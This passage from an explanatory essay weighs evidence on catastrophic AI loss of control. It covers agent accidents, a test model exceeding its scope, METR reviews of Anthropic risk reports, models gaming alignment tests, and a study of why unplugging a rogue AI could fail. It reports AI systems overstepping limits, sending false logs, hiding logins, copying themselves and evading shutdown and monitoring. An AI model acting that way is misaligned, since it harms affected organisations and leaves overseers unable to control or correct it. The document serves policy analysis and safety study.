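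Cools and Hobbhahn could both be right, since OpenAI chose to reduce the safeguards and its agent also did something OpenAI didn't want. The choice of words matters most when a company decides what to fix. If it thinks of the agent as a rebel, it may try to train a better-behaved model and leave a powerful access token in a file. If it treats the accident purely as human error, it may fix that one error and be unprepared when an agent finds another way around its limits. Knight made this second mistake in 2011, without any AI. These incidents alone can't show whether such behavior could lead to a much larger loss of control.

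### What accident reports leave out

A single accident is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible. Railway's chief executive told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" after it had already happened. But even a large collection of such reports can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many jobs they do or how many failures stay private. Three public deletions would be much more worrying if agents had worked on 1,000 live databases than if they had worked on 10 million. Grigorev and Crane chose to write about their accidents, but other owners may prefer that their customers never find out.

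Accident reports also can't show whether people would have done better. People deleted databases by mistake long before coding agents existed, but there is no public count of those mistakes to compare against. It also isn't always clear whether to attribute an accident to people or to automation. Knight's losses came from an automated system, but they began when a technician forgot to update a server. Waymo's safety record is more informative than any of these cases because it includes the miles driven and a human baseline.

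The accidents that autonomy prevents are even harder to count. The US Air Force can credit its collision-avoidance system with saving particular pilots because each rescue is dramatic and the aircraft records it. Most prevented accidents leave nothing to investigate. Claude Code, for example, had advised Grigorev to keep his new website separate from the course platform. If he had followed this advice, the deletion would probably not have happened, and nobody would have reported that the advice prevented it.

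## Assessments of catastrophic loss of control

No AI system has yet caused a disaster from which people couldn't recover, so researchers can't estimate the chance of one by counting past cases, as they do with car crashes. The absence of past cases is also weak evidence that the risk is low. By the 3/n rule, ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a true rate of one every three or four years, and those ten years would include older AI systems that could do far less than today's.

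Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. For now, governments have to rely on scenario analysis, outside reviews of AI companies and expert judgment.

Expert judgment is probably the weakest of these kinds of evidence. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10% to the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, even though the second event is part of the first and so can't be more likely. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a more recent estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment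 science at Anthropic. His estimate is a forecast about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he had called most current models "pretty well aligned" but worried about later ones.

Scenario analysis at least shows where people disagree. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break each route to catastrophe into steps and look for barriers that could stop it. They consider three outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can no longer influence the long-term future. An AI failure could black out a continent without causing any of these outcomes if people later restored power.

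They decline to estimate a probability. Estimates vary so much because differences in the probability assigned to each step compound. If a route has five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole route has about a 3% chance. At 90% per step, it has about a 59% chance.

### Losing control through dependence

The passive route needs no malfunction and no bad intention. It requires that:

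1. Organizations give AI systems authority over important decisions, because the systems do the job better or more cheaply.
2. People lose the skills, staff or equipment to take those decisions back.
3. The systems' decisions stop serving people well, perhaps because conditions have changed.
4. Retraining staff, replacing the software, changing the law and every other way of restoring human control stop working for good.

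The first step is already happening, and the second appears in an early form where operators have had little manual practice in years, as may be true at the ENEOS column. AI companies are also handing some of their own work to AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic because Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

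The fourth step is the most disputed. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't lead to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A plant whose operators have forgotten how to run it can hire operators from another plant or go back to a simpler controller.

Returning to manual control would be harder if every plant had made the same choice. A company that did so would have higher costs than its competitors, and the officials who could order all of them to return might themselves depend on AI for advice. These pressures make lasting dependence plausible in a single industry. Extending the argument to a whole society also requires showing why nobody would ever regain the ability to change course, which is much harder.

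Tests of AI models can't settle whether dependence on them will lead to a catastrophic loss of control, because the problem is in the organizations that use them. A perfectly reliable system might even create more dependence than a faulty one, since its owner would have less reason to keep a backup.

### A system that resists correction

In the active route, a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers and users don't want, and it acts to stop them from correcting it. For this to end in catastrophe:

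1. Training produces a misaligned goal that persists across different situations.
2. Tests fail to reveal it before people give the system access to important tools.
3. The system avoids shutdown or acquires resources because doing so helps with that goal.
4. It gets past its restrictions and keeps itself running.
5. People fail to stop it before the damage becomes permanent.

The third step doesn't require hostility. Staying on and having more money or computers may help a system achieve almost any goal. Sienicki and Sienicki say that this depends on the system and its constraints, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI will seek power. In the off-switch game, for example, a robot that was unsure what a person wanted usually had reason to let her switch it off.

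The first step is the most disputed. Archer and Suhendra, who objected to calling OpenAI's agents "rogue", think language models only continue what somebody else has started. Others think longer training on difficult tasks could produce lasting goals that nobody chose.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. Like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July, this shows that a model can exceed its authority and do harm outside a test. These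 incidents are relevant to catastrophic loss of control but don't settle the question, because a model can do such things while trying to finish its assigned task, without any lasting goal of its own.

The evidence on the fourth step is more direct. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether the most capable agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

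### Failures that spread between systems

A catastrophe could also begin with an ordinary software fault. For that to happen, essential services such as electricity, hospitals, payments and transport would have to rely on the same model or supplier, so that one fault or attack affected them together. Their fallbacks would also have to fail, perhaps because each relied on another service that was down. Finally, the damage would have to grow faster than people could repair it and leave them unable to rebuild.

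The early steps have precedents on a smaller scale. In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio electricity company, and its operators didn't realize that power lines were going out of service. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In 2026, driverless cars stopped across Wuhan, which suggests how a shared AI system might fail in many places at once.

Crews restored most of the power within days of the 2003 blackout, which illustrates why the last step is the disputed one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after a severe disaster. Anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why none of them would adapt. Of the three routes, linked failures are therefore probably the most likely to cause a very large disaster and the least likely to cause a permanent one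 on their own. A misaligned system that deliberately blocked repairs would make recovery much less certain.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to show that the active route is unlikely for its own models. Its main claims are that:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm.
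- Severe misalignment that affects a model in general, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm.
- If a model did misbehave, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic is less confident about the last claim if the misalignment is both general and undetected, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that a catastrophe would then be prevented.

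METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

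The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and they judged the company's argument and evidence without investigating the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had reached similar conclusions before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. Its main objection was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of the same model causing a catastrophe by automating research, but said that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of other evidence, including its own tests.

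Pieces of evidence that share a weakness can look much stronger together than they are. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that undetected general misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, exercises with deliberately flawed training, a review of the actual training, and its alignment tests. It says each reason alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". In a simplified example, suppose four checks each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all four miss it less than 1% of the time, but that could rise to nearly 30% if one skill, such as recognizing a test, lets a model pass them all.

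### When limited capability no longer protects people

If models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, each more capable model weakens the argument that they are safe, even if earlier models behaved well. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR still considered the catastrophic risk low. This threshold matters because AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to improve safeguards.

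Sienicki and Sienicki write the general problem as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is AI systems' ability to do things with serious consequences, C_control is people's ability to understand, limit and stop those systems, and t is time. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap G widens. The two have no common scale, so the formula can't be used to tell when the gap becomes dangerous. A widening gap may also be harmless for a while if safeguards began with a large margin.

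Once a model could cause a catastrophe, its developer would have to show that it wouldn't try, or that safeguards would stop it. Showing that it wouldn't try is difficult when models can recognize tests. Cotra (2026) also notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests. Showing that safeguards would work requires better monitoring than METR thinks Anthropic had. A developer might also get little warning, because abilities and behavior could change suddenly as models get larger, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment.

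Outsiders may also have trouble checking the evidence. METR let the four companies in its early 2026 review withdraw without public notice until they approved the release of their information. It admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its judgments, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

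Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

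### Cutting the power

Many people assume that, if all else failed, somebody could unplug a runaway AI system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do this quickly. They treat cutting the power as the last of six responses, each of which can fail:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
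|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the AI | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its logins | The developer or cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| 4. Shut down the data center | The data center's operator | The operator refuses or doesn't respond, and a court order takes time |
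| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data center companies | They miss a connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6. Cut power from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

In one example scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates extra logins for itself, collects payments disguised as consulting fees and sends its owner false logs. The model's original developer has no control over this version or the computers it runs on.

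Officials would first have to find those computers. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so it could be in far more places. Even if officials found the right building and cut its grid connection, on-site backup power might keep the computers running, as it did at data centers in two recent events. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that authorities might eventually get a court order, but that the agent could copy itself elsewhere first.

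Colgan and colleagues accept that legal obstacles might quickly disappear if officials faced a threat to civilization, which is why they chose a moderately dangerous system. Their case is still important for preventing catastrophes, because a system may be easiest to stop while the danger is moderate and people still disagree about whether it is an emergency. Even in an emergency, ignoring the law wouldn't help officials find the computers or turn off the backup generators.

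A capable system could make several of the six responses fail by deceiving staff, faking its monitoring data or taking over the software that would carry out a shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues describe such a combination of failures as what a hostile system would try to arrange. The chance of all six failing could therefore be much higher than the one in a million that would result if each failed independently one time in ten.

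Any safety plan that relies on a last-resort shutdown needs a realistic estimate of how often it would work. A company that assumes shutdown would stop 99% of runaway systems, when it would stop only half, underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of 50. Earlier measures have to provide more of the protection, such as logins that expire, limits on where copies can run, and contracts that let developers stop models on other companies' computers. People also need to practice using these measures.

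Governments could create a faster legal power to stop AI systems, but Colgan and colleagues say current proposals concentrate on who should make that decision and neglect how to carry it out. Yet Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. A shutdown prompted by a false alarm could also do serious harm if the same data center ran software for hospitals, and the potential harm will grow as more services depend on AI.

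The Brown study covers only US law and mainly considers agents that can't quickly move to other computers. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can copy itself faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

### The case for only partial autonomy

If people can't count on stopping a system later, one option is never to give it full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the more control people give up to a system, the greater the risks to people. They define a fully autonomous system as one that can write and run its own code without limits that people set in advance. They think partly autonomous agents can provide many of the benefits with less risk.

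One example is a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was false. An autonomous system with authority to retaliate might not have made that check, and a mistaken strike could not have been undone.

The best reply is that partial autonomy can provide much less control than it seems to. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, reviewers missed most of the hidden defects, and Mitchell herself later argued that supervising agents wears people down. Mitchell could answer that these problems are a reason to give agents smaller jobs and to give people better conditions for checking them, since removing a weak reviewer doesn't make the agent safer.

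The disagreement is narrower than it seems. An F-16 that pulls up without the pilot's approval isn't fully autonomous by this definition, because engineers chose its one maneuver in advance. A coding agent in a sandbox is harder to classify because it writes and runs its own code, but only within limits it didn't choose.

### Capable systems that don't act

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a larger change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want developers to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Researchers could use the system to study diseases or materials without giving it control of a laboratory.

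The Scientist AI could also act as a check on agents by estimating the probability that each action would cause harm before the agent took it. Other software would block the action if the probability was too high. This resembles the reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex, except that the reviewer would have no goals of its own. But the acceptable probability of a catastrophic harm is tiny, and it is hard to verify that an AI can tell a risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

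In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. Advisory systems have to wait for a person at every step, so they are slower and more expensive to use. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own experiments, training data and calculations can learn more from the same resources. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, which experimented on working plants, is a small example of this kind of learning.

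Google and ENEOS moved from advisory systems to direct control, but Evonik was still using an advisory system in 2026. Branwen's argument seems strongest where mistakes do little harm or someone else bears the loss. It is weaker in a chemical plant, where the owner could lose far more from one bad action than it saves on staff.

Supporters of Bengio's proposal can reply that governments often stop competition from rewarding dangerous products. For example, airlines can't gain an advantage by flying aircraft that regulators consider unsafe. But a ban on powerful agents would need to work in every country able to build them, and some developers would have strong reasons to break it. Even Amodei defends keeping Anthropic among the leading developers, partly because he thinks that position gives it more influence on safety.

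It may also be easy to turn an adviser into an agent. A programmer could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve a goal and have other software carry out each answer. Developers would therefore have to control what people connect to the system as well as how it is trained. Branwen's best objection to the proposal is that many users would want to connect it to such software. The best reply is that a trustworthy adviser would still be useful for checking agents even if some people misused other copies.

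### The price of delay

Caution also harms people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, from disease, accidents and other causes. Slower economic growth would also keep some people poor for longer.

Whether delaying powerful AI would save lives overall depends on how much the delay reduces the risk of human extinction and how many deaths earlier advances would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year delay meant losing advances that would have prevented a tenth of one year's deaths, or 6 million. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly 1 in 1,300. If the advances would have prevented only 1% of deaths, the break-even figure would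 be about 1 in 13,000.

Counting future generations makes the case for caution much stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that delaying space colonization would prevent an enormous number of future lives. But he concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because extinction would prevent all future lives. His argument depends on giving weight to people who may never exist, which many philosophers reject.

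A better argument for faster development is that waiting may not reduce the risk at all. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one catches up, people lose a year of benefits and may end up in more danger. Supporters of delay therefore need to explain what researchers would do with the extra time and how to stop other developers from overtaking those who pause. RAND's case for releasing driverless cars early doesn't settle the question, because it relied on the cars improving after release, and no one could improve an AI system after a failure that caused human extinction.

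A pause could apply only to general-purpose agents with broad access. A controller that can adjust only two valves on a distillation column could keep running, because it has no plausible way to take over a data center. Even this limited pause could delay some of the largest expected benefits of AI, such as faster medical research, because they may come from those agents.
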